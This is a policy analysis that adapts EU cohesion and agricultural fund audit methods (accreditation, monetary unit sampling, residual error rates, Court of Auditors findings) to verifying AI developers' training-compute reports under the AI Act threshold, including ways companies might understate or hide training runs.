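In cohesion policy, the audit authority has 21 months from the programme's approval to audit a new managing authority's systems, so the managing authority can be handling money well before anyone has tested its systems. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2116* (2021) is stricter for agricultural spending and requires the body that pays farmers, called a paying agency, to be accredited first. A ministry accredits the agency if its organisation and internal controls meet minimum conditions set by the Commission, and the Commission reimburses only what accredited agencies spend. Where a country has several agencies, a related regulation on EUR-Lex requires the body that coordinates them to meet minimum criteria and be accredited for handling their financial information.

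An agency that stops meeting the conditions gets a deadline to fix the problem and loses its accreditation if it misses the deadline. Each year a certification body, which can be a private audit firm, gives an opinion on the agency's accounts and on whether the control system works. The member state appoints the firm for at least three years, and the firm must be independent of both the agency and the ministry that accredited it.

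Accreditation in advance makes more sense for compute than for roads. No later audit can recreate the evidence if nobody switched on the chips' counters during a training run, whereas a contractor has another copy of any invoice the town loses. A regulator could therefore require a developer's recording system to pass a test before the developer starts any run that it expects to cross the threshold. The Commission already expects an estimate at that stage, so the test would fit the existing timetable. However, a slow or understaffed regulator would delay the use of expensive chips.

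### The same roles at a developer

For an AI developer, a single computing job takes the place of the road. In the earlier example, a job of 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data took a model over the EU's threshold. The table follows that job through a chain of checks modelled on the one for EU funds.

| EU role | Counterpart | What it does with the 3 × 10^24 FLOP job |
|---|---|---|
| Town | The research team | Runs the job and states which model it is for |
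| Managing authority | A compute-recording team outside research | Checks that statement against the logs and decides whether the job counts |
| Accounting function | Finance or compliance staff | Add the job to the model's running total and prepare the notification |
| Audit authority | An independent second checker | Tests the recording system and recalculates a sample of jobs, including some that the developer left out |
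| Commission | The AI Office | Reviews the yearly file and repeats some of the second checker's work from the raw logs |
| European Court of Auditors | An auditor of the AI Office | Draws its own sample and reports whether the AI Office's conclusions were right |

A cloud company that runs the job scheduler would act as an intermediate body. The developer could rely on the company's logs but would remain responsible for them. The Commission expects managing authorities to re-perform some of an intermediate body's work where possible. A developer could do the same by running a job of known size and checking what the cloud company records.

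The yearly file, modelled on the assurance package, would contain a list of models and large jobs with their totals, a declaration by an executive, the second checker's opinion, and a report on errors and corrections. It would give the AI Office grounds to believe or doubt the two-week notifications, but it cannot replace them.

The last role is the hardest to fill. The European Court of Auditors has a mandate to examine the EU's revenue and spending, which doesn't cover FLOP counts. It or another body would need the power to inspect both the AI Office's files and the developer's logs. Without access to the logs, an auditor could establish that the AI Office had followed its procedures but not whether the figures were right.

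### Key requirements for recording compute

No regulator has drawn up an Annex XI for compute. The six requirements below are the author's illustration of what one might contain.

1. **Automatic logging.** The scheduler records every job above 10^22 FLOP (about 7,000 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation), with the number of chips, the running time, the number format and the counter readings. It adds up smaller jobs by project, so that splitting a job does not hide it. An auditor can test this by running a job and looking for the record.
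2. **Separation of duties.** Researchers propose a label for each job, but only the recording team can approve or change it. The system keeps the old label, the new one and the name of whoever made the change.
3. **A full register of chips.** The register covers every chip that the company and its subsidiaries own or rent, and accounts for each chip's hours as training, serving users, other research, repairs or idle time. The auditor compares it with invoices and cloud contracts.
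4. **Written counting decisions.** For each large job left out of a model's total, the file gives the rule that allowed this and the evidence. If a failed experiment later supplies data to a model, somebody has to reopen the decision.
5. **Retention of logs.** The company keeps the original logs, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, for five years after a model's last update. The EU period for project documents is also five years, from the end of the year in which the managing authority makes its last payment.
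6. **Sign-off by a named executive.** One person declares that the totals are accurate and the list of models complete, and has the authority to delay a release until this is true.

The first three requirements should be essential in the EU's sense, because weaknesses there would undermine all the others. If a developer does well on every other requirement but its register omits 5,000 chips rented through a subsidiary, the register gets a 3 under the EU's method, and so the system as a whole probably does too. Averaging the scores would still give the developer a good mark.

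### Who could make the second check

A company's **internal audit** department tests the company's own controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses how an AI developer might staff this department. The paper is about controlling catastrophic risks, but most of the trade-offs also apply to compute records. In-house auditors can examine secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An auditor who used to work in the training team might also have to check controls she had designed. Outsourcing the whole function looks more independent and is quick to arrange, but the developer has to share its most sensitive information with another company.

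Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. One advantage, in their view, is that the developer can keep its most secret records from the outsiders. Their example is a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. This approach would work poorly for a compute figure, because the auditor needs to check whether the records support the answers.

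Timing is also a problem. Internal auditors usually visit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major model releases, so three models could come out between visits. Even the rapid reviews they recommend take six to eight weeks, longer than the two weeks the AI Act allows for a notification. A yearly audit is reasonable for the recording system, which changes more slowly than the models, but for a model near the threshold, the second checker would have to start when the developer plans the training run.

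An **accounting firm** would be good at the routine checks, which may be the more important part of the job. Matching a chip register to invoices, or finding out who can edit a log, is close to what such firms already do. They would need engineers to judge whether an experiment had really failed. The agricultural rules are a useful precedent because the member state appoints the private auditor. If the developer appoints and pays the firm, the firm has a reason to keep its client happy.

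A **licensed evaluator** would be a specialist in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of accredited private auditors for leading AI companies, covering safety and security in general. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor sees and how far a reader can trust the conclusion. The levels also differ in whether the auditor could find a training run that the company had not disclosed:

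| Level | Time and access to compute records | Could it find an undisclosed run? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | No | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with compute allocation records and samples of training logs | No | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with continuous monitoring and compute accounting | Yes, if it is large and the accounting is adequate | Several million dollars a year |
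| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Yes, even if it is fairly small | Several million dollars a year |

Compute accounting means comparing all the compute a set of chips could have delivered with the uses the company declares for it. Brundage and colleagues regard a gap between the two as informative in itself, because the company may not understand its own activities or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

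An EU audit authority works at something like AAL-2. It gathers its own evidence and tests the system, but it assumes that its sample is representative and that nobody has hidden part of the population. That assumption is fairly safe when towns must declare their spending to be reimbursed. A copy of the EU's chain at a developer would also reach only about AAL-2, and Brundage and colleagues expect undisclosed training runs to go undetected at that level. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. A full chip register, checked against outside records, is probably the most useful part of AAL-3 to introduce early.

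They also warn against what they call portfolio blindness, in which an auditor correctly approves a company's best-known system but doesn't examine a riskier one. A second checker could make the same mistake by precisely recalculating the compute for the flagship model without checking the developer's other models.

The auditor could be a **public body**, as the EU requires of the audit authorities for its funds. A developer could not dismiss it or negotiate its fee, but it would have to recruit engineers, who are scarce even at the AI Office. Regulation 2021/1060 offers a sensible compromise by letting a private body do the audit work under the public authority's responsibility. For compute, a public authority could choose the firm, set the tests and keep the working papers, while developers paid a levy. That authority should not be the AI Office, because the Office would then be reviewing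 its own audits.

If private auditors do the work, someone has to check them. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Commission already does much of this in the EU's chain when it re-performs an audit authority's work. The AI Office could do the same for compute, which would be a better use of a small staff than recalculating every figure.

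### Several public bodies, one company

The comparison with the EU is weakest where the EU's chain depends on separate public bodies, because a developer's researchers, recording team and internal auditors all work for the same company. Reporting to the board protects an internal auditor from a research director who wants a training job relabelled, but not from a board that wants the model to stay below the compute threshold.

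Separation within a member state is not perfect either, because the managing authority can do its own accounting and the whole country gains when the Commission accepts its claims. But several organisations would have to go along with a false claim, whereas at a developer a few people under one chief executive might be enough.

The Commission can limit itself to re-performing a small sample because an independent public authority has already examined the original evidence. If a developer's second checker is its internal audit department, the AI Office's staff are the first outsiders to open the logs. Single audit depends on proven earlier work, and they have none to build on. The AI Office would do better to start with extensive re-performance at every developer and reduce it only after the results have matched for a couple of years, as the EU does for programmes with a good record. At least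 the number of visits would be manageable, since there are far fewer developers near the threshold than the 400-odd programmes in cohesion policy.

If a paying agency's control system fails, the ministry can withdraw the agency's accreditation and, in principle, have another public body pay the farmers. No other company can take over an AI developer's compute records, so the regulator has to get the developer's existing management to repair the system. Its leverage depends on what it can withhold until they do.

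## Sampling and error rates, and why compute reports need a different test

The Commission needs to know roughly how much of a programme's spending is irregular before it withholds money. Audit authorities estimate this by checking a sample of claims and projecting the errors onto the rest. The method suits spending because a programme can have thousands of claims, and few matter much individually. Parts of it are worth keeping for compute reports, but using it unchanged would miss the cases a regulator cares about most.

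### Drawing the sample

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) gives audit authorities two ready-made statistical methods. Simple random sampling gives every claim the same chance of selection. Monetary unit sampling gives every euro the same chance, so larger claims are more likely to be selected. The second method makes sense when claims vary a lot in size and the big ones tend to contain the big errors.

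Suppose a programme has declared €500 million and the audit authority decides to check 108 claims. Dividing €500 million by 108 gives €4.63 million, and the auditors check every claim above that amount. Say there are 28 of these, worth €180 million in total. The auditors draw the other 80 claims from the remaining €320 million, so each one represents €4 million of spending. They list the remaining claims, pick a random starting point, count forward in steps of €4 million and select the claim in which each step lands. The claim for the town's €200,000 road has a 5% chance of selection, and a €2 million claim has a 50% chance.

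The auditors sample only items with a positive value from the spending that the member state has included in its payment applications. Items at or below zero, which are mostly corrections, go into a separate group for which nobody calculates an error rate.

### How trust in the control system sets the sample size

Auditors accept a small risk, usually 5%, of approving accounts that contain too much error. They treat this as the product of the risk that errors arise, the risk that the control system fails to stop them, and the risk that the auditors' own checks miss them. For EU funds they generally set the first risk high. If that risk is 100% and a good control system lets through 12.5% of the problems, the auditors can accept a 40% chance of missing what remains, because 100% × 12.5% × 40% = 5%. If the control system lets through half, they can accept only a 10% chance.

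A 40% chance of missing a problem corresponds to a confidence level of 60%, which is the legal minimum for a highly reliable control system. The minimum for an unreliable one is 90%. The confidence level then enters the formula for the sample size in monetary unit sampling:

n = (z × B × s / (T − A))²

Here n is the number of claims to check and B is the declared spending. T is the tolerable error, at most 2% of B, and A is the error the auditors expect to find. The standard deviation s measures how much error rates vary from claim to claim, and z is a number from the normal distribution that rises with the confidence level. For the €500 million programme, T is €10 million. If the auditors expect €5 million of error and a standard deviation of 0.1, the four grades of control system lead to these samples:

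| Grade of control system | Confidence level | z | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, works well | 60% | 0.842 | 71 |
| 2, needs some improvement | 70% | 1.036 | 108 |
| 3, works only partially | 80% | 1.282 | 165 |
| 4, essentially does not work | 90% | 1.645 | 271 |

The law sets only the highest and lowest levels, and those for grades 2 and 3 are customary. A member state with a poor control system undergoes almost four times as many checks as one with a good system.

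The actual sample can be smaller. Auditors may stop at 50 claims if the system has grade 1 or 2. They may also test only whether the error is too high, without calculating a lower limit, which reduces z. At 60% confidence, z drops to 0.253 and the formula gives seven claims, so the legal minimum of 30 applies. A sample that small is weak evidence by itself. Most of the assurance comes from the earlier audit of the control system, and if the auditors graded the system too generously, 30 claims may not be enough to show it. Audits of an AI developer whose recording system nobody has yet graded should start at 90% confidence.

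### From the sample to an error rate

Suppose the auditors find €4 million of irregular spending in the 28 large claims. They checked all of these, so they just add up the errors. Among the 80 sampled claims, three are entirely ineligible, including the road, for which the town never ran a tender. Another four are 25% ineligible. The seven error rates add up to 4 (three times 100% plus four times 25%), and each sampled claim represents €4 million, so the projected error is €16 million. Adding the €4 million from the large claims gives €20 million, a total error rate of 4%.

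The €200,000 error in the road claim adds €4 million to the projected error because the sampled claim represents many others that nobody checked.

At 70% confidence, the projection in this example has a margin of about €7.3 million either way, so the true error is probably between 2.5% and 5.5% of spending. The auditors had planned for a margin of €5 million, but the errors varied more than they expected. Because the projected error is above 2%, they conclude that there is too much error. They would have accepted the spending if both the projection and its upper limit had been below 2%. If only the projection had been below 2%, the result would have been inconclusive and they would have had to do more work, such as checking more claims.

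Auditors don't project every error. If a managing authority gave every town in one region the same faulty tender documents, the error is systemic, and the authorities look for all the claims it affects. The auditors then add the actual amount to the total error. Very occasionally, they can show that an error was a one-off and leave it out of the projection.

### The residual error rate

The total error rate describes the spending before the member state has corrected anything. The residual error rate describes what is left:

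R = (E × P − C) / (P − C)

E is the total error rate and C is the amount the member state withdraws because of the audit. P is the declared spending, minus anything still under examination and any deductions made for other reasons. If nothing is under examination, P is €500 million and E × P is €20 million. Setting R to 2% and solving for C gives:

C = (0.04 − 0.02) × €500 million / 0.98 ≈ €10.2 million

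Withdrawing exactly €10 million would not quite be enough, because it would leave €10 million of error in accounts reduced to €490 million, an error rate of 2.04%. If the member state also set aside €50 million for further examination, P would be €450 million and the withdrawal about €9.2 million.

Of the €10.2 million, the auditors found €4 million of irregular spending in the large claims and, say, €2.2 million in the seven sampled ones. The member state has to withdraw this €6.2 million and also the remaining €4 million or so, which nobody has traced to any claim. This second amount is an extrapolated correction. The European Commission's *Methodological Note on the Preparation, Submission, Examination and Audit of Accounts* (2023) includes such corrections among those that member states report for 2021–2027.

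So a residual error rate of 2% doesn't mean that 98% of the spending followed the rules. In the example, the projection implies that about €13.8 million of irregular spending is still somewhere in the claims. The EU has protected its budget by refusing to contribute to €4 million of unspecified spending. This works well for money because euros are interchangeable.

The 2% is the materiality threshold, the level of error above which auditors treat the accounts as unreliable. Auditors use this conventional threshold to plan the sample and to judge the result. They use the total error rate to judge the control system and the residual rate to judge the accounts. In the table of audit opinions that Interact reproduces, a total error rate between 2% and 5% leads to a qualified opinion with limited impact on the control system, even if corrections have made the accounts acceptable. A rate above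 10% leads to an adverse opinion.

This method has not brought the error rate for EU spending as a whole below the threshold. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, noted that the rate was still 3.6% in 2024, down from 5.6% in 2023.

### One run can decide everything

Suppose an AI developer's log contains 1,000 computing jobs, and one of them takes a model over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who draws a simple random sample of 30 jobs has a 3% chance of including that job. The auditor would have to sample 950 jobs to have a 95% chance. Even if five jobs each took a different model over the threshold, a sample of 30 would miss all five about 86% of the time.

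The same sample would be much more likely to catch a problem in EU claims. If 50 claims out of 1,000 were irregular, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 79% of the time. It doesn't matter much which one auditors find, because all 50 point to the same weakness in the managing authority's checks.

The EU's separate rules for small populations would not help. If a population has fewer than 300 items, an audit authority may use a non-statistical sample that covers at least 10% of them. For a developer with 40 large training runs, that could mean checking only four, so a misreported run would have a 10% chance of being checked.

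Sampling weighted by size is an improvement because the largest runs are certain to be in the sample, just as the largest claims are. The auditor would check the flagship model's main training run every time, provided the log records its compute correctly.

### Why an average error rate does not settle the legal question

A compute report can have an error rate below the EU's 2% and still leave out enough compute to take a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP across all its models, and its only mistake is to have left out the job of 3 × 10^24 FLOP from the earlier examples. The error is 1% of the total, but that job was enough to take a model over the threshold.

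A much larger error can be harmless if the model is far above the compute threshold either way. A single percentage therefore makes a poor materiality threshold for compute. Materiality depends on how far each model is from 10^25 FLOP. If a developer reports 5 × 10^24, the law would treat the model differently only if the developer had left out as much compute again. At 8 × 10^24, leaving out more than 2 × 10^24 is enough, which is 25% of the reported figure. At 9.8 × 10^24, it takes just over 2%. This is far less than the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows, so an auditor would need a more precise figure from the developer before settling a case that close.

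Extrapolated corrections don't work for compute reports either. Suppose an auditor samples a developer's jobs and projects that its totals are 4% too low. Adding 4% to every model's total would raise a model reported at 9.8 × 10^24 operations to 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold, even though the auditor had found no operations missing from that model's total. A member state can give up €4 million without identifying the projects it came from, but the AI Act's duties apply to the developer of a particular model.

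The average is still useful for judging the developer's recording system. If 10% of the jobs in a sample have the wrong label, the system is poor, and the auditor should check more jobs and rely less on the developer's own review. EU auditors draw much the same conclusion from a high total error rate.

### Overstatement and understatement

The EU method assumes that people claim too much, so the auditor starts from the claim and looks for proof. If a town claims €200,000 but has invoices for only €150,000, the auditor counts an error of €50,000. If it claims €200,000 but has invoices for €250,000, the auditor counts no error and doesn't set the difference against another town's overclaim, because the loss falls on the town and not on the EU budget.

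In compute reports, the harmful error is understatement, which EU auditors ignore. Suppose the developer's log records the 3 × 10^24 FLOP job from the earlier example as 3 × 10^23. An auditor who asks whether the evidence supports at least 3 × 10^23 FLOP will find that it does, so the auditor has to ask whether there is evidence of more.

Sampling weighted by recorded size makes this worse, because understating a job also makes the auditor less likely to select it. Suppose the auditor checks the 10 largest recorded jobs, then draws 20 of the remaining 990 by this method. Those 990 jobs have a recorded total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so each sampled job represents 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares the understated job's chance of selection under this approach with its chance in a simple random sample of 30 jobs.

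| How the log records the job of 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Simple random sample | Sample weighted by recorded compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 3% | 100% |
| As 3 × 10^23 | 3% | 15% |
| As 3 × 10^22 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |

If the developer understates the job's compute a hundredfold, the auditor would have been more likely to find it by giving every job an equal chance of selection. Neither method can find a job that the developer leaves out of the log, however large the sample. The EU's rule that auditors sample only positive amounts would likewise exclude a job recorded as zero.

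Auditors call working from a reported figure back to the evidence "vouching", and working from independent evidence forward to the report "tracing". Suppose a cloud company's bill shows that a developer rented 4,000 H100s for nine days, which at 40% utilisation is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To trace this compute, the auditor starts with the bill, finds the job in the developer's log, reads the decision on whether it counts, and, if it does, checks that the model's total includes it. A break at any step is a possible omission. Tax inspectors look for undeclared income in the same way when they compare an employer's payroll with what the employees declared.

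### A test designed for compute

A workable test would treat large runs, small jobs and missing records separately. The figures below are illustrative, since no regulator has set any.

The auditor examines every run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, whether or not the developer counted it towards a model. This includes failed experiments and the generation of training data. A cluster of 16,384 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for at most 200 such runs. In practice there would be far fewer, because the chips are also used for small jobs and for answering users' questions. A developer with ten times as many chips could have ten times as many runs, in which case the auditor could use a higher cut-off for work on models that the developer has already notified.

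The auditor also has to decide what counts as one run. EU auditors face a similar choice and may sample whole projects or individual payment claims. If the unit were a single job in the scheduler, a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into 15 jobs of 8 × 10^23 and keep each below the cut-off. A better unit would combine all the jobs that continue from the same saved parameters, along with any that produced private data for them.

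Sampling works well within a single training run. EU auditors can check a random selection of the thousands of invoices in a claim and project the result onto the whole claim. Compute auditors could do the same with chip counters, which measure utilisation, the figure outsiders find hardest to check. If utilisation varies between chips with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the counters of 100 randomly chosen chips give the average to within about one point, at 95% confidence. For a run at 40% utilisation, this estimates the run's compute to within about 2.5%. The auditor has to choose the chips, and the developer must not know in advance which ones.

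The closer a model's reported compute is to the threshold, the more small jobs the auditor needs to sample. Suppose the jobs below the cut-off that the developer left out of every model's total add up to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model reported at 5 × 10^24, the auditor may not need a sample, because adding all of these jobs would bring it to only 9 × 10^24. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 would cross the threshold only if more than half of the omitted compute belonged to it. In that case, the chance that none of 30 sampled jobs belonged to it would be about one in a billion. For a model reported at 9.8 × 10^24, 5% of the omitted compute is enough, and to rule that out with 95% confidence, the auditor would need to draw 59 jobs and find none that belonged to the model.

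These calculations assume that a job's chance of selection depends on the compute it really used. The auditor should therefore weight the sample by chip-hours from the cloud bill or another outside record, not by the FLOP figures in the developer's log. If the sample reveals a systemic error, such as a project code that engineers used for two models, the auditor should trace every job with that code, as EU auditors do with the faulty tender documents.

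Compute audits need a stricter rule for missing logs than the EU's rule for missing documents. The European Commission lets auditors, in exceptional cases, exclude a claim or replace it with another when its documents are unavailable. A developer could exploit such a rule by deleting logs. A compute auditor should instead assume that a job without logs used the most compute its chips could have delivered while it ran, until the developer produces better evidence.

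The checks on large and small jobs cover only jobs that appear somewhere in the records. To find unrecorded jobs, the auditor needs a register of chips compiled from the records of chip suppliers, cloud companies and data-centre operators rather than from the developer's. The auditor then picks a chip and a date at random and asks the developer what the chip was doing then. The developer should be able to show a logged job, a repair record or evidence that the chip was idle.

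Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and hides a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that occupied 16,384 of them for 21.4 days. The run took up slightly under 1% of the year's chip-days. An auditor who draws 30 chip-days at random has a 25% chance of hitting the run, and one who draws 300 has about a 94% chance. Each draw takes fairly little work, because the auditor looks up one chip on one day rather than recalculating a whole run. If the developer leaves the run out of its log, a sample drawn from the log can't find it, but a sample of all chip-days is still as likely to.

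The chances depend on how complete the register is. If the developer used chips that no supplier or cloud company reported, the auditor cannot draw them in a sample. The developer could also falsify log entries for the hidden run, and the auditor would then need evidence from outside the company to contradict them.

The auditor should give a conclusion for each model instead of an error rate for the whole company. The auditor corrects the reported total for any omissions, then adds the most that unchecked jobs and unexplained chip time could contribute. If this upper figure is below 10^25 FLOP, the auditor can accept that the model is under the threshold. If the corrected total is above the threshold, the developer has to notify the Commission. If the threshold lies between the two figures, the auditor needs to do more work, as in an EU audit where the projected error is below 2% but its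 upper limit is above 2%. If the developer cannot explain three of the 300 chip-days, that suggests about 1% of the fleet's time is unaccounted for, which is enough for a training run above the threshold. The auditor could not rule out an undeclared model until the developer had explained that time.

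## How often the EU's checks miss errors

An auditor who relies on someone else's checks needs to know how many errors those checks miss. The evidence for cohesion policy is unusually good, because the European Court of Auditors spent six years repeating checks that national auditors had already made. Its 2024 review brings together the results, which are poor enough that nobody should copy the EU's system for AI developers without changing it.

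### The Court's test

The Court's statistical sample of 1,157 transactions from 2017–2022 covered 125 programmes in all 27 member states and the United Kingdom. Audit authorities had not verified 80 of these transactions, of which 71 involved financial instruments, such as EU-backed loans, and nine were outside the authorities' own samples. The member states had also finished correcting their accounts for almost all of the sampled spending, so the Court counted only the errors that were left.

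The Court also examined how each audit authority had done its check, which let the Court tell whether the authority had misread the evidence or had never asked for it.

This approach dates from 2017. In The Brussels Times' *EU auditors and the European Commission at odds about error rate*, the Court says that it had itself relied too much on single audit until then.

### What the Court found

One transaction in four broke some legal requirement. The Court could quantify the error in about 60% of these cases, or 171 transactions, which was 15% of the sample. Projected onto all the spending, these errors came to about 4.8% of the money. The share of money is lower than the share of transactions because many errors affect only part of a claim, such as a few hours of overstated staff time. But in around a quarter of the transactions with additional errors, more than 80% of the declared spending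 was irregular.

The transactions came from 87 assurance packages. In 51 of them, the Court found errors that the audit authority had missed, and in 43 of those, the errors pushed the residual error rate above the 2% materiality threshold. These 43 packages accounted for about 45% of the spending in the sampled packages.

Over the same six years, audit authorities themselves reported a residual rate above 2% for only 33 of the roughly 1,600 yearly packages that member states submitted. The Court compared its own rate with the audit authority's 138 times, returning to many packages in more than one year. Its rate was more than two percentage points higher in 42 of these comparisons, and more than five points higher in over half of those 42.

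The Court found weaknesses in the work of 40 of the 43 audit authorities it reviewed. Seven had problems with how they drew their samples. For around a third of transactions, the audit file had too little detail for an experienced outsider to follow what the auditor had done and why. Without that detail, the Commission cannot repeat the check.

National auditors do catch errors, and the Court's figures allow a rough estimate of the share they catch in public procurement. In the transactions that the Court examined, national auditors had already found and corrected 80 procurement errors, and the Court found another 33 problems. The auditors had therefore caught roughly 70% of the known problems. The true share may be lower, since the Court could have missed some too. But the Court could quantify only 11 of the 33, so the problems the auditors missed may have been less serious.

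Procurement is also where national auditors have improved most. Procurement errors accounted for 45% of the Court's error estimate in 2007–2013 and 9% in 2017–2022. In between, this weakness drew repeated scrutiny from outside the national systems, and the Commission ran an action plan that included better audit checklists. The Court thinks the plan helped.

### Error rates since 2009

The decline from one budget period to the next did not last. The Court's review covers the first two rows of the table. The Baltic Times' *ECA auditor Laima Andrikiene says spending errors, rising debt entail risks* (2025) gives the rates for 2023 and 2024. Apelblat's *The devil in the details* (2026) gives the rate for 2025, which the Court published in October 2026.

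| Period | Estimated share of cohesion spending in error |
|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | 6.0% |
| 2017–2022 | 4.8% |
| 2023 | 9.3% |
| 2024 | 5.7% |
| 2025 | 6.6% |

Small changes in this table mean little. The Court examined about 190 cohesion transactions a year in 2017–2022, so a rise from 5.7% to 6.6% could easily be chance. The fall from 6.0% to 4.8% may also be partly due to a change of method, because in 2017 the Court began drawing its sample from accounts that the member states had finished correcting. But every annual estimate since 2010 has been at least 3%.

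The jump to 9.3% is too large to dismiss in this way, and its timing suggests that full EU funding may have contributed. The Court's results for a given year mostly cover claims that member states declared between one and a half and two and a half years before that year's end. Its results for 2022 and 2023 therefore cover the two accounting years in which the EU first offered to pay 100% of project costs because of the pandemic. The rate for 2014–2020 programmes was 6.7% in 2022, the highest of the six years in the review, and rose to 9.3% a year later. Such a rise would be expected if authorities check less carefully when none of the money is theirs, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the pandemic also disrupted inspections and left member states with more money to spend in a hurry. According to The Brussels Times, the Court did not audit the effect of the move to 100% funding.

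### Auditors who accept declarations

The Court concluded that the audit authorities could have prevented 170 of the 171 missed errors, and it connected 124 with shortcomings in their work. In several of its examples, auditors accepted a beneficiary's own statement that it met a condition, without looking for evidence. Companies declared, for instance, that they were small enough for a grant reserved for small firms, or that they had not claimed the same cost from another fund.

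The Youth Employment Initiative helps young people who are not in work, education or training. In two French projects, the only check on whether participants qualified was their own statements, and the audit authorities did not test even a sample of these. When the Court did, it found that a quarter of the participants it checked had jobs. In a Spanish university programme, eight of 30 successful candidates either worked for another university or were already postgraduates at the one hiring them.

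The French and Spanish auditors were public officials, independent of the people making the declarations, and had nothing obvious to gain by believing them. The most likely explanation is that a signed form is already in the file and satisfies the checklist, while testing it means getting records from somebody else.

A compute auditor would face the same temptation many times a day. Suppose a researcher has labelled a job of 3 × 10^24 FLOP as a failed experiment, which keeps it out of a model's total. The label is a self-declaration, even if it is stored in a well-designed database and a manager has approved it. To test it, the auditor has to find out whether any later training run read data the job produced. An audit procedure that only required confirming that each excluded job has a written justification would repeat the French mistake.

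Another Spanish case involved records created after the fact. Spain's rules for the Youth Employment Initiative required participants to be on a national register, partly so that officials could confirm they were out of work and education. The Court examined four operations that gave employers rebates on social security contributions. In three of them, the body in charge of the rebates, which was also the official beneficiary of the funding, had registered the young people retroactively, sometimes years after the rebate, and without having known anything about them. By then, nobody could establish whether the participants had qualified.

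The register looked complete, so an auditor who checked only that each participant was listed would have found nothing wrong. AI developers could easily produce records like this without meaning to deceive anyone, for instance if staff label a year of jobs the week before an audit. The auditor should check when each label was written and give little weight to any added after the model's total compute was known.

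### Questions that invoices cannot answer

National auditors often find a cost that doesn't belong to a project, but less often find that a whole project was ineligible. Ineligible projects and breaches of the state aid rules made up only 3% of the errors that audit authorities reported in 2018–2022, but about a fifth of the errors that the Court quantified and 42% of the Court's estimate of error by value.

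In Portugal, the fault was in the national rules, which were inconsistent with EU law on state aid. That law allows aid only for activities that would not have happened without it, and for many schemes it assumes this condition is met if work starts after the application for funding. Even a careful auditor who tested projects only against the national rules would have passed them. The corrections eventually came to more than €174 million.

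An AI developer will also have its own rules, probably in a long internal document interpreting the Commission's guidelines. Checking that staff followed the document is useful, but it won't reveal errors in the document itself. If the document excludes all compute used to run grading models, for example, the company's totals could all be too low even though each job complies with company policy. The auditor should therefore check the developer's counting rules against the law before sampling any jobs. This takes little time, because there is one document and there may be thousands of jobs.

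Ambiguous rules caused roughly a quarter of the errors in the Court's sample, and in most of those cases the managing authority itself had misunderstood the rules. Simpler rules seem to help. The Court found errors in one in five transactions where the EU reimbursed actual costs, compared with one in 24 where projects received flat rates or fixed amounts.

With flat rates, however, an error in the formula affects every claim that uses it. A Czech managing authority set up a scheme in which beneficiaries could claim an investment as a direct cost and then count its hypothetical depreciation again when calculating indirect costs, so every project under those rules claimed too much. If the Commission prescribed a standard utilisation figure for estimating compute from chip-hours, auditors would have one less thing to dispute. But if the figure were too low, every developer's total would be too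 low, even if they all applied it correctly.

### Corrections that stop at 2%

Member states usually withdraw just enough spending to reach a residual error rate of 2%. The rules tolerate that rate, so by withdrawing more they would give up claims without gaining anything. Likewise, according to the European Commission's *Annual Management and Performance Report for the EU Budget* (2026), the Commission corrects cohesion programmes only when their residual rates exceed 2%, to bring them down to that threshold.

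A member state that corrects its accounts to a residual error rate of exactly 2% leaves no room for another mistake. In the €500 million programme, each sampled claim represents €4 million of spending. If the Commission finds that one more sampled claim was wholly ineligible, the projected error rises by €4 million and the residual rate goes from 2% to about 2.8%. The Court found that around 17% of the packages whose rates it or the Commission recalculated to above 2% had originally reported exactly 2%.

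Some of the reported error rates were also misleadingly low because audit authorities could include advance payments to financial instruments in the spending they audited. These advances are large and rarely contain errors, so they dilute the rate. If €100 million of a €500 million programme consists of error-free advances and 2.4% of the rest is irregular, the reported rate for the whole programme is 1.9%.

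A compute regulator could avoid the first problem by raising the upper estimate of a model's compute by a fixed allowance for errors that auditors tend to miss. Nobody has measured how large that allowance should be, so the regulator would have to start with a guess.

### Desk reviews and compliance audits

The Commission's compliance audits, which repeat some of the national auditors' checks, find many errors that its desk reviews miss. In 118 of the 162 compliance audits (73%), the Commission concluded that the audit authority had underestimated its residual error rate. In 67 of them, the recalculated rate was above 2%. The European Court of Auditors points out that many of the irregularities had been missed by both the national authorities and the desk reviews.

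The 73% would be lower if the Commission chose programmes at random. The desk reviews deserve some credit for helping it choose where to go. But the Court, which selects transactions in proportion to spending, not by risk, also found that audit authorities had missed errors in more than half of the packages. The Commission and the Court have some reason to disagree, yet they came to much the same view of the national auditors.

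An AI Office official who had only a notification of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and a page on how the developer calculated it would be as limited as a desk reviewer who sees no invoices. The official might notice that the stated number of chips could not have delivered the stated total, but would not be able to tell if the developer had classified a job wrongly.

### The Commission's case

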